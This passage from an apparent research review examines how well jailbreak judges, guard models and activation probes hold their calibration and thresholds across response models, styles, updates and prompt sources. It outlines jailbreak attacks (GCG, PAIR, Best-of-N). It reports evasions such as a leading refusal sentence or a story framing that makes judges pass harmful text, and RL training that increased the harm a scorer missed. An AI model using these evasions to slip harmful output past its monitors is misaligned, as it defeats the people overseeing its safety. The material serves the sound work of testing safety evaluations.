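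Small samples inflate ECE. Suppose a guard is 80% confident in some of its verdicts and is right on exactly 80% of those verdicts in the long run. In a bin with five of them, the observed accuracy will differ from 80% by 13 points on average, by chance. With 100 verdicts, the average difference is about 3 points. ECE includes the size of each gap but not its direction, so chance errors in different bins never cancel.

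How much this matters depends on how the scores are spread. Confidence in a two-way verdict is never below 50%, so only eight of the 15 bins can contain responses. A perfectly calibrated guard would have an ECE of roughly 13% if 45 responses were spread evenly across those eight bins, but about 2% if all 45 were in the top bin.

The results fit this pattern, with ECE across the nine guards averaging 28% on the four smallest subsets (33 to 45 responses) and 23% on the six larger ones. Chance could therefore explain the smaller differences between response models, but it is unlikely to explain a range as wide as 10.5% to 49.4%.

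WildGuard's ECE was 13.1% on the whole set but averaged 19.8% across the ten subsets. Sampling noise probably accounts for some of the difference. The rest may arise because WildGuard is too confident about one model's responses and not confident enough about another's, so the errors cancel in the whole set. If an evaluator calibrates on a mixture of response models, the calibration can be accurate overall but wrong for each model.

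Liu and colleagues also tested responses from GPT-4 and Claude 2. All nine guards had an ECE of 0.0% on GPT-4's responses, and seven had an ECE below 1% on Claude 2's. The attacks had mostly failed, so most responses were clear refusals, which are easy to classify. A low ECE on refusals does not show whether f is accurate at high scores, where its accuracy would matter if a later jailbreak worked.

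### A temperature fitted on one dataset and reused on others

Liu and colleagues' correction trial comes close to directly testing whether a calibration carries over to other datasets. They fitted one temperature per guard on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which many of the safe ones resemble unsafe ones, and reused it on the rest. Average response ECE fell for eight of the nine guards, but by at most 3.3 points. For the ninth, MD-Judge, it rose from 11.4% to 14.5%, with increases on all four response datasets. This is probably because MD-Judge was one of the few guards that were not overconfident to begin with.

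For the three Llama Guard versions, they also fitted a temperature on 100 examples from WildGuardMix, the collection that includes WildGuardTest. The table gives the ECE on WildGuardTest responses.

| Guard | Uncorrected | Temperature from XSTest | Temperature from 100 WildGuardMix examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 14.2% | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 12.8% | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 11.1% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

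Reusing the temperature made two of the three guards worse. Using 100 labels from a similar source improved all three, but most of the error remained.

The trial included two methods that need no labels. Contextual calibration divides the probability of each verdict by the probability the guard gives that verdict for a blank input. It lowered the average prompt ECE of five of the six guards, but raised MD-Judge's response ECE from 11.4% to 33.3%. Batch calibration uses the guard's average probabilities over an unlabelled batch, and it raised the average prompt ECE of all six guards. On SimpleSafetyTests, which contains only harmful prompts, it raised WildGuard's ECE from 4.4% to 25.2% because it treated the guard's correct tendency to flag these prompts as a bias.

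Newer guards can be better calibrated. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports an ECE of 4.3% for a guard that gives its verdict without written reasoning, and applying a single temperature lowers this to 1.5%. But accurate guards can have unreliable scores. Lek and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate guards on their benchmarks, had a high rate of errors made with more than 90% confidence.

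### Judges on outputs that another judge had flagged

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Leo Schwinn and colleagues collected 6,642 new human labels. They took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and attacked four response models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen-3-32B. They used five attacks:

- Direct prompting sends the plain request and samples several responses.
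- GCG adds a string of characters that an algorithm has optimised to make the model comply.
- GCG-REINFORCE does the same but also uses a judge's scores to guide the optimisation.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the prompt repeatedly.
- Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts with random changes to the characters of the prompt, and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful.

The labellers rated each response from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 and above as harmful. The labels measure whether the model complied, so instructions that would fail in practice can still count as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and obtained the rest through Labelbox, a data-labelling company. They checked 90 of the Labelbox labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful.

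The preprint reports 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%) in total, but the percentages must be swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. It also reports that the number of responses falls at each step from a rating of 1 to a rating of 5, which would be impossible if 5,205 were rated 3 or higher. The ICML 2026 abstract gives the same total but no split between harmful and harmless responses.

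Schwinn and colleagues then tested four judges on a subset of 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless for every pairing of model and attack, so guessing would get 50% right. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the larger Gemma. JailJudge, another judge, had an AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B's responses that ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG. Random scores would give 0.5.

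These results don't describe all outputs, because people labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged with a score above 0.5. Schwinn and colleagues explain that most attack attempts produce obvious refusals, and that labelling those would have used up their budget. But without these easy cases, the only harmless responses left are ones StrongREJECT wrongly flagged, which other judges are more likely to get wrong too.

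To illustrate how large the effect can be, suppose StrongREJECT flags 1,000 of 10,000 outputs, and a second judge then rates all 10,000.

| Outputs | Number | Flagged by the second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged by StrongREJECT | 220 | 154 (70%) |
| Harmless, flagged by StrongREJECT | 780 | 429 (55%) |
| Harmless, passed by StrongREJECT | 9,000 | 180 (2%) |

The second judge's accuracy is 57.5%, close to guessing, on a balanced sample of the outputs that StrongREJECT flagged, and 93% on all 10,000 outputs. AUROC is also higher on the full set. If the second judge ranks a harmful output above a harmless one 60% of the time when StrongREJECT flagged both, and 98% of the time when StrongREJECT passed the harmless one, its AUROC is 0.60 on the flagged outputs and 0.95 on all of them.

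The 93% accuracy is also misleading. Only 154 of the 763 outputs that the second judge flags are harmful, so four in five of its flags are wrong. The selected sample is therefore more informative than overall accuracy for an evaluator who counts flags as successful attacks. It also matches the case where an evaluator uses a second judge to confirm StrongREJECT's flags.

The selection also hides any harm that StrongREJECT missed. The example assumes there is none, but the audit can't confirm this because it has no labels for outputs that StrongREJECT passed. Importance weighting can't correct for this, since those outputs had no chance of being labeled. Labeling a random sample of them would have given some information, though harm may be so rare among them that a small sample would contain little of it.

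*JailMeter* (2026) suggests that responses that are not refusals can be judged. It reports 97.27% accuracy for its own judge on 330 human-labelled jailbreak responses, none of them refusals. The judge first extracts evidence from the response, then counts an attack as successful only if the response matches the malicious intent and answers it completely. The same team built the judge and the test set, which probably raised the measured accuracy, and their definition of success is stricter than Schwinn and colleagues' definition of harm.

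### Errors that judges share

Schwinn and colleagues found that consulting several judges often fails to correct one judge's mistakes. For some harmful requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. Averaging their scores also produced no clear correlation with the human ratings.

JudgeStressTest, a dataset for studying these shared errors, contains 971 responses that at most one judge classified correctly. A further test measured whether such responses are also hard for judges that were not used to select them. If judges made independent errors, a held-out judge's accuracy on responses the other judges misclassified would be close to its overall accuracy, a little above 50%. Instead, it fell to as low as 17%.

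ReliableBench, their other dataset, keeps only the 41 of the 100 requests on which judges are most accurate. This raises average judge accuracy to 70%, from 57% according to the preprint's text or 53% according to a figure caption. Some of the improvement is probably luck, because the researchers selected the requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy. The benchmark also leaves out the requests that are hardest to judge, so a model that passes it may still give harmful answers to those.

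### Correcting attack success for false positives

Jailbreak research usually reports an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a harmful answer. The standard method counts a request as a success if at least one response is flagged. This favours attacks that make many attempts, such as Best-of-N, because each attempt is another chance for a false positive.

Schwinn and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. In the example they highlight, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. They also recommend collecting several flagged responses per request. If 22% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one flagged response is harmful is 22% with one flag and 71% with five. But a judge often repeats the same mistake on the same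 request, so 71% is probably too high.

The correction leaves out harm that the judge missed. For a set of individual responses, the full formula is

true harm rate = flag rate × precision / sensitivity.

Multiplying by precision alone gives the true success rate only if sensitivity is 100%. Schwinn and colleagues could not estimate sensitivity because they had no human labels for responses that StrongREJECT scored as harmless. Their corrected figures are therefore best read as the part of the success rate that human labels support. An attack that produces harm in a form StrongREJECT tends to miss would look weaker than it is.

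Precision also falls when harm becomes rarer, even if the false-positive and false-negative rates stay the same, so evaluators need to measure precision separately for each attack and response model.

### A dedicated classifier and three general judges

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, June 2026) audited four judges for both precision and sensitivity on 596 HarmBench responses. Three people labeled each response, and Gao took the majority label as correct. The judges were the Llama-based HarmBench classifier and three small general-purpose models prompted as judges (Phi-3.5-mini and two sizes of Qwen2.5).

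The responses appear to be the same 596 that Liu and colleagues used as one of their datasets, so the two audits are not independent. Liu and colleagues count 270 of them (45.3%) as harmful, and this count reproduces Gao's accuracy results exactly. His percentages therefore imply the following counts.

| Judge | Responses flagged | Harm rate before correction | Harm rate after precision correction | Harmful responses missed |
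|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 315 | 52.9% | 44.1% | 7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 216 | 36.2% | 29.4% | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 8.4% | 7.9% | 223 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 3.0% | 2.7% | 254 |

The precision correction brings the HarmBench classifier's estimate close to the true rate of 45.3%. It moves the other three estimates further away, because those judges' main error is missed harm and the correction only lowers estimates. Gao acknowledges that the correction does not help judges with low sensitivity but still recommends that researchers report the corrected rate next to the raw success rate.

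The comparison favours the HarmBench classifier because HarmBench's developers validated it on these responses. Gao did not tune the prompt for the general judges, and he notes that his wording may explain some of the harm those judges missed. The judges are also small, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about the much larger models that many evaluators now use as judges.

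Gao also found that adding a refusal sentence before harmful text reversed 39% to 88% of the general judges' correct "harmful" verdicts, but almost none of the classifier's. An attack that used the classifier's weights reversed 21 of 30 verdicts.

### A misplaced threshold or a lost ranking

All three audits find scorers whose output differs widely from human labels. Liu and colleagues and Schwinn and colleagues also find that a scorer's errors depend heavily on where the responses come from, which Gao did not test. The HarmBench classifier is the clearest case because researchers have tested it on several sets of human labels. Its accuracy was 90.1% on Gao's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports 78.3% agreement on 200 jailbreak responses that three experts labelled for *JailbreakBench* (2024), a benchmark for comparing attacks. On direct requests in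 Schwinn and colleagues' balanced sample, its accuracy was 45% or 58%, depending on the response model. The samples differ in their models, attacks, labellers and selection, so these results don't show how much each factor contributed to the spread in accuracy.

A drop in accuracy can have two causes. The scores may all have moved up or down while harmful responses still tend to score higher than harmless ones. A new threshold or a refitted calibration can correct for that shift. Alternatively, the scorer may no longer rank harmful responses above harmless ones. The usual calibration methods can't fix this because they keep the scores in the same order.

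Of the three audits, only Schwinn and colleagues' reports AUROC, which measures ranking separately from the choice of threshold. JailJudge's values of 0.48 to 0.64, measured only on responses that StrongREJECT flagged, indicate poor ranking, so moving its threshold would not help much within that group. A correct calibration map for JailJudge on these responses would probably be almost flat, giving nearly every response a probability close to the group's average harm rate. An evaluator could still use the map to estimate that average, but not to pick out the harmful responses.

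Qwen2.5-7B flagged 50 responses and was right about 47 of them. It may rank responses well but have too strict a threshold, or it may recognise only a few obvious kinds of harm. Gao reports results at only one threshold, which isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. Gao's method also gives each response a probability of harm, so computing AUROC from the existing scores could show which is right.

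Liu and colleagues report no AUROC either, but some of their results show poor calibration alongside good verdicts. On jailbreak prompts, for example, WildGuard has both a high F1 and a high ECE. *CorrectGuard* (2026) shows the same pattern with AUROC in a related task. It trains models to predict whether a guard's verdict is correct, then tests them on datasets held out of training. The best ECE was 0.206, so stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average, but AUROC stayed high. An operator could still have used those scores to decide which verdicts to check first.

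Comparisons between response models may be valid even when the absolute harm rates are wrong. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), different judges gave different harm rates but ranked versions of a model in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. However, these correlations only measure agreement between judges, and Schwinn and colleagues' results show that judges can agree and still be wrong.

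*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two models built from the same pretraining run are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks more often than two models from separate runs on the same data. Using WildGuard's refusal labels, the correlation was 0.203 higher for models from the same run. Two of the researchers then labelled the same 1,200 responses, from four models, and their labels gave a difference of 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294). The direction of the result held, but the labels record whether a model refused, not whether its response was harmful.

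Human labels can be uncertain too. For *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), two people labelled 300 responses for refusal without seeing the judges' verdicts. Qwen3Guard matched the final human labels on 90% of responses in Egyptian Arabic and 95% in Levantine Arabic, but on only 77.5% in Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters and numerals. The two people agreed on only 75% of the Arabizi responses. Some of Qwen3Guard's apparent loss of accuracy on Arabizi may therefore come from uncertain labels, and recalibrating on them would carry that uncertainty into the new calibration.

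## Experiments that change the response style or the model version

An experiment can separate factors that varied together in the audits by changing one and keeping the rest fixed.

### The same harm in a different style

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed only the style of the responses. They took 100 responses from JailbreakBench's human-labelled set, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bullet list, a formal news report and a story. A person then labelled the rewritten responses without seeing the original labels, and agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time. The harm stayed the same, so any change in a judge's verdicts came from the change in style.

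The judges were the HarmBench classifier, WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, a guard model built on Google's Gemma. Of the response styles, storytelling changed their verdicts most. The table gives the published error rates as counts.

| Judge | Harmful missed, original (of 50) | Harmful missed, story (of 50) | Harmless flagged, original (of 50) | Harmless flagged, story (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
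| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 35 | 5 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The HarmBench classifier's false-negative rate rose from 0.12 to 0.36. The news style raised it from 0.12 to 0.24, while bullet lists changed no judge's false-negative rate by more than 0.02. Eiras and colleagues give no error bars because the judges' outputs did not vary between runs, but 50 harmful responses is a small sample. WildGuard's rise from one miss to six could be due to chance, although the HarmBench classifier's rise is too large for that.

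Eiras and colleagues used only the judges' verdicts, so here the calibration map f has two values, one for flagged responses and one for passed ones. Of the responses that the HarmBench classifier flagged, a similar share were harmful in the original style (80%) and in the stories (82%). Of those it passed, 13% were harmful in the original style and 30% in the stories.

The original f would estimate that 39% of the stories are harmful, and the Rogan–Gladen correction with the original error rates would give 26%, but the true share is 50%. A response model whose style merely became more like fiction would therefore look much safer. The classifier also raised fewer false alarms on stories, so part of the change is a general shift towards "safe" verdicts, which a lower threshold might correct.

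The experiment doesn't measure how much style changes between real model releases, because a separate model rewrote the text on request. Eiras and colleagues also attacked the judges, and some of the attacks made WildGuard classify every harmful response as safe.

### Judges trained on older models' answers

A new model generation changes more than response style. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained judges on answers from one group of models and tested them on answers from another. The older group included Gemma 2 and Qwen2, and the newer one included Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. A judge saw a question with one correct and one incorrect answer, both from the same model, and had to pick the correct one. It scored a point only if it chose correctly with the answers in both orders.

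The main results come from DeepScaleR, a collection of olympiad-style maths problems. For each group of answers, Singh and colleagues trained three language models as judges with three training methods each, giving nine judges. The table shows percentage-point changes in accuracy on questions the judges had not seen in training. The averages are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Comparison | Average change | Range |
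|---|---|---|
| Judges trained on older answers: newer test answers instead of older | −3.6 | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| Judges trained on newer answers: older test answers instead of newer | −1.6 | −3.4 to +1.9 |
| Judges with no such training: newer test answers instead of older | −3.5 | −4.7 to −2.7 |
| Newer test answers: judge trained on older answers instead of newer | −4.1 | −7.6 to −0.3 |
| Older test answers: judge trained on newer answers instead of older | −1.1 | −3.3 to +2.1 |

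The drop in the first row may only mean that newer answers are harder to judge, because judges that never trained on the older answers dropped about as much. Singh and colleagues conclude from it that the judges are not future-proof. The last two rows are better evidence because they compare judges on the same test answers. On newer answers, judges trained on older answers scored 4.1 points lower than judges trained on newer ones. On older answers, the judges trained on newer answers were only 1.1 points behind, so training on newer answers transferred better to older answers than the reverse.

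The drops were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Judges trained on older answers lost 0.1 to 1.8 points when grading newer ones. New questions could matter more than new models. On DeepScaleR, one judge scored 10.2 points lower on new questions than on questions it had seen in training.

Singh and colleagues measured how well judges recognise correct answers to general questions. They did not test harm labels, probabilities or thresholds, so their results are not direct evidence on whether f carries over. They also grouped the models by how often each model answered correctly. The newer models are more capable and mostly larger, so the effect may come from ability more than age.

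### A response model trained against its own scorer

Lee and colleagues tracked harm more directly while training two response models with reinforcement learning. In most runs, the reward was based on Jev's harm probability, so training favoured responses that Jev scored as safe. They compared the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299 and used other models as reference judges of harm.

With Jev's probability as the reward, harmful responses that Jev confidently passed became less common in all 11 runs according to the main reference judge, Qwen3Guard, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. In the main run on Llama-3.1-8B, they fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all responses to harmful prompts. But among harmful responses, the share that Jev confidently passed rose in 37 of 44 comparisons (11 runs under four definitions of harm), because training reduced the harm that Jev detected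 faster than the harm it missed.

This pattern would make an old calibration too optimistic. Suppose harm falls from 10% to 4% of responses, while the share of harmful responses that the scorer misses rises from 20% to 40%. With no false alarms, the scorer would flag 2.4% of responses, and an evaluator who still assumes that it misses 20% of harmful ones would estimate a harm rate of 3%. The evaluator would be right that the model became safer but would overstate the improvement.

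The form of the reward mattered too. When Lee and colleagues rounded Jev's probability to a reward of 0 or 1, confidently passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. When they used WildGuard as the scorer, confidently passed harm did not change with Qwen3Guard as the reference judge, but with gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model, as the judge, it rose significantly in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the responses that caused that rise open with a refusal and then supply what the user asked for.

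These figures depend heavily on the reference judges. Two people labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of training. Of the responses that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard flagged, only 13.3% had a final human label of harmful. Lee and colleagues calculate that the reference judges overstate the amount of missed harm seven- to ninefold. Because the human labels cover only those 50 steps, they cannot confirm that the amount of missed harm fell.

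### An update to the scorer

An evaluator can test a scorer update without new harm labels by rescoring saved responses. Lee and colleagues did this with successive versions of Jev, 1.13.0 and 1.14.0. The two versions gave the same verdict on 98.2% to 99.3% of items, depending on the dataset. On WildGuardTest, confident misses fell from 30 to 29. At the old confidence threshold of 0.93, 97.3% of confident verdicts were correct, still above the required 95%. Choosing the threshold again would have lowered it to 0.86, but only because of one or two of the 100 calibration items. The team kept the old threshold because a difference of one or two items is likely to be noise.

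This is good evidence that the threshold held after one update, and Lee and colleagues describe it as a single case. Agreement between verdicts is weaker evidence about f, because a response keeps its "safe" verdict even when its stated harm probability falls fivefold, from 0.05 to 0.01.

### Why a probe depends on one model's coordinates

Updating the response model can also change a probe's score for the same text. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of the model's activations by a fixed weight and adds the results:

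s = w · h + b,

where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. Training sets w for the coordinates of one particular model. The next version may represent the same information in different coordinates.

Suppose a model's activations have only two coordinates, with harmful texts at (1, 0) and harmless ones at (−1, 0). A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 scores them 1 and −1, so a threshold of 0 separates them perfectly. If an update rotates all activations by 90 degrees, harmful texts move to (0, 1) and harmless ones to (0, −1), and the old probe scores both 0. The model still separates harmful from harmless text, and a new probe with w = (0, 1) would work perfectly.

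A different update might add 2 to the first coordinate of every text. Harmful texts then score 3 and harmless texts score 1, so harmful texts still rank higher and AUROC stays at 1. But the old threshold now flags every text, and the false-positive rate rises from 0% to 100%.

### Simulated embedding drift

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports the most alarming figures on frozen classifiers. The researchers turned 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, into embeddings, which are lists of activations that each represent a whole text. They trained a linear classifier on most of these embeddings, then altered the embeddings of the test comments and applied the classifier to them without retraining it.

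AUROC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, which is chance level. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, but the classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator who monitored only average confidence would see a modest drop. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 1.2% to 22.6% at the largest disturbance.

Sahoo and colleagues simulated this drift without updating any model. They acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings differently and list the size of real drift as an unknown.

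The simulated drift also seems much larger than they describe. They equate a noise level of 0.02 with a turn of about 1 degree, but their formula adds independent random noise of that size to each of the 896 coordinates. The total noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, enough to turn an embedding of length 1 by about 31 degrees. The noise is also drawn separately for each text, so it destroys information that a real update might only move to other coordinates. Retraining the classifier might not recover that information.

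Sahoo and colleagues also simulate drift by adding the same vector to every embedding. As in the two-coordinate example, this should move all scores by nearly the same amount and leave the ranking almost unchanged. Yet they report an AUROC near chance for this drift too, which is hard to reconcile with their formula. Their experiment supports the warning that confidence can stay high when a classifier fails, but it is poor evidence of how often real updates cause such failures.

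### Probes on real successors

Studies of real successor models are more encouraging. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) takes probes that separate harmful from harmless prompts in a base model and tests them on its distilled successors, which developers make by training the base model on a stronger model's written reasoning. The probes transferred even though the activations had rotated, so a measured change in the activations does not by itself show that a probe has failed.

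*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) also checks the threshold, by running the same prompts through a model before and after an update. When Qwen2.5-7B was updated to its instruction-tuned version, the false-positive rate at the old threshold stayed within the study's twofold limit. Das and Fioretto, whose work the paper discusses, found that probes lost accuracy at most layers after the same update, and they advise retraining. The two results can both be true, since a probe may miss more harmful prompts without flagging many more harmless ones. A twofold limit is also loose for live traffic, because it would allow the false-positive rate to rise from 1% to 2%, doubling the number of false alarms.

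The same paper describes a study of compressed models in which a probe's AUROC remained good, but its flag rate at a fixed threshold fell after pruning (removing some of a model's weights). According to that study, a good AUROC also does not show that the compressed model still refuses harmful requests.

The position in the text from which a probe takes its input may also matter. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for authorship, not harm, by reusing them after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. The probes worked on activations from the text itself but carried over only partly at the final position, where the model forms its answer. Sahoo and colleagues took their embeddings from that position.

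Probes can also remain predictive after a long stretch of ordinary training. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained a probe on the Apertus-8B checkpoint from step 400,000 and reused it on the final checkpoint, from step 2,627,000. The reused probe had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.79 for a probe trained on the final checkpoint. These probes predict whether a model will do well on a task, so the result applies to harm only by analogy.

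*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) proposes replacing the raw coordinates of a text's activations with their similarities to the activations of a fixed set of reference texts. If an update rotates all activations together, these similarities stay the same. After fine-tuning on refusal data, the AUROC of probes transferred this way changed by about one point, while that of probes trained on the same model fell by more.

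Most of these results concern ranking or accuracy. They suggest that an update often leaves a usable probe, but not whether f carries over.

### Comparing two releases with a declared judge

A developer deciding whether to release an update may care more about whether it is worse than the old version than about its exact harm rate. In *SURE*, Han, Jung and Lee propose a protocol for this decision. The developer fixes a set of safety prompts, declares in advance which judge will label the responses, and runs both versions on every prompt. The developer then compares the paired verdicts with an exact statistical test and, depending on the result, releases the update, blocks it or escalates the decision.

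Pairing matters because only prompts with changed verdicts help to tell the versions apart. Suppose both versions answer the same 1,000 prompts, and the new version is unsafe on 20 where the old one was safe, and safe on 6 where the old one was unsafe. The unsafe rate rises by only 1.4 percentage points. But if the versions were equally safe, a split at least this uneven between the 26 changed verdicts would happen less than 1% of the time.

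Han and colleagues applied the protocol to 10 model pairs with 12 judges, which gives 120 decisions. The test rejected the update in 56 of them. Other paired tests agreed with it in 95 of 96 comparisons, so the choice of test hardly mattered. The result depended heavily on the choice of judge, and the number of judges that led to a rejection ranged from 0 to 11 across the model pairs. Since no pair was rejected with all 12 judges, the 56 rejections must come from at least six pairs on which the judges disagreed.

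Five people also labelled 300 cases and agreed closely (Fleiss kappa 0.823, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In the audit, Han and colleagues found judges that they call stable but uninformative. For example, a judge that passes everything would give perfectly repeatable results and never block a release.

SURE does not require f to hold for the new version, but it assumes that the judge scores responses from both versions the same way. Suppose the old release gave the original responses in Eiras and colleagues' experiment and the new release gave the stories. The HarmBench classifier would flag 55 of 100 responses from the old release and 39 of 100 from the new one, so the protocol would record an improvement although the harm had not changed. Human labels on a sample of responses from both versions could reveal this error.

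### Low calibration error across three response models

The strongest contrary evidence on calibration itself comes from *ProbGuard*, a guard model that uses the first ten steps of a response to predict how likely the finished response is to be unsafe. Its input is the prompt and the probabilities that the response model gives to possible next tokens. To obtain the correct answer for each case, the researchers let the response model continue 16 times and counted how many continuations a trained judge called unsafe.

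ProbGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 3.7% and ranged from 0.7% to 9.9% across nine combinations of three models (Qwen3-8B, Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B) and three prompt datasets. Most existing guards had far higher errors, although their developers mostly built them to classify text already written, not to predict how it will continue.

The paper does not make clear whether any of the three response models was held out. According to its description of the set-up, the researchers used all three to construct the calibration targets, which suggests that each contributed training data. But in a later table, ProbGuard is listed as trained with Qwen3-8B, and the same results are repeated for all three models. If the table is right, Llama and Gemma were new to ProbGuard, and the low ECE is evidence that calibration carries over to new response models. If all three contributed training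 data, the results only show that one guard can learn to be calibrated on several models at once.

Even on the favourable reading, the test covers three unrelated models and no successive releases. The test prompts were new but came from the same three datasets as the training prompts. The same trained judge supplied the training targets and the test answers. Its verdicts matched 94.3% of the labels on one dataset, but a bias in the judge would not show up in ProbGuard's ECE, because ProbGuard would have learned the same bias.

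ECE also tends to be low when a response model seldom gives harmful answers, as with GPT-4 in Liu and colleagues' audit. On prompts from one dataset, a version of Qwen3Guard that classifies unfinished responses had an ECE of 0.9% on Gemma's responses and 18.0% on Llama's. ProbGuard's lowest ECE values are also on Gemma's responses.

### Few tests on successive releases

Few studies test harm scores on successive releases of one model. Lee and colleagues compared two releases of a scorer and followed response models through training, and a few studies reuse probes on a model's direct successors. None of the experiments above fits f on human harm labels for one release of a response model and then checks it at each score on the next release. The change in f from an ordinary update is therefore still largely unmeasured.

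*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies. None published enough to trace a safety evaluation to the system that users reach. Providers may also change prompts, moderation layers or routing rules without releasing a new model. An outside researcher who collects responses before and after an announced update may therefore not know everything that changed.

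## Experiments that freeze a threshold and change the prompts

Operators of live systems often block or review everything that scores above a single threshold. To test whether such a threshold carries over, researchers set it on one collection of prompts, freeze it, and apply it to another.

### Setting and freezing the threshold

The researchers first choose an acceptable false-positive rate α, often 1% or 5%. The threshold is the score that a share α of the harmless source prompts exceed:

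τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores of harmless source prompts.

With 1,000 harmless prompts and α = 5%, the threshold lies just below the 50th-highest score. Setting it requires no attack prompts. The researchers then measure the false-positive rate and the detection rate (one minus the false-negative rate) in the target.

Either the detection rate or the false-alarm rate can mislead on its own. If every score is slightly higher in the target than in the source, the detector catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms, so someone who measured only detection would report an improvement.

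Freezing the threshold matters because a threshold chosen on the test data meets its false-positive target automatically. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the model reads), fixes a threshold for each training run and applies it to the test data and all the stress tests. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) sets its 1% threshold on the same harmless texts that it uses for evaluation, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors, since an operator has to choose the threshold in advance.

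These experiments measure how often a detector catches attack prompts, not how much harm reaches users.

### From curated prompts to real users' prompts

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal signals:

- MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious. It flags prompts whose pattern of nearest neighbours is unusual for harmless text.
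- GradSafe compares the gradients that a prompt produces (the changes that training on it would make to the model's weights) with those of safe and unsafe reference prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the activations.
- A linear probe, trained on MTK's reference prompts, separates malicious from harmless activations.

The baseline was windowed perplexity, which measures how improbable stretches of the prompt are according to a language model. Tehabsim and colleagues ran all five on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, with attack prompts from twelve families. These response models date from 2023 and 2024, so the error rates may not apply to current models.

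The thresholds were set for 5% false positives on Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then applied to two collections of real users' prompts, ToxicChat and WildChat. On ToxicChat, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts, depending on the response model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and response model had false positive rates above 5%.

Some of the excess could be chance, because each threshold came from only 200 Dolly prompts and so depended on about ten high scores. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone could plausibly produce a false-positive rate of up to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 combinations exceeded that on ToxicChat. When the researchers set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat, the rate was lower than with the Dolly threshold, so sample size does not explain the gap.

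A prevalence shift can't explain the rise in the false-positive rate either, because it would leave that rate unchanged. The harmless prompts were different. MTK and the linear probe also had 300 Dolly prompts among their harmless references, which probably made other Dolly prompts look especially safe and lowered the threshold. But windowed perplexity uses no reference prompts, and its false-positive rate still rose to between 12.2% and 17.4% on ToxicChat. Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either.

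Setting the thresholds again on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought false positives back to around 5%, but detection fell. The table gives the linear probe's results, with detection averaged over the twelve attack families.

| Response model | False positives on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | False positives on ToxicChat, ToxicChat threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
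|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 3.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 2.8% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | about 5% | 40.3% |

The probe was the same in both cases, so the higher threshold accounts for the whole drop. An evaluator who measured false positives on Dolly and detection on the attacks would have reported 95% detection at 5% false positives for Llama-2, but no threshold tested on real users' prompts achieved both rates.

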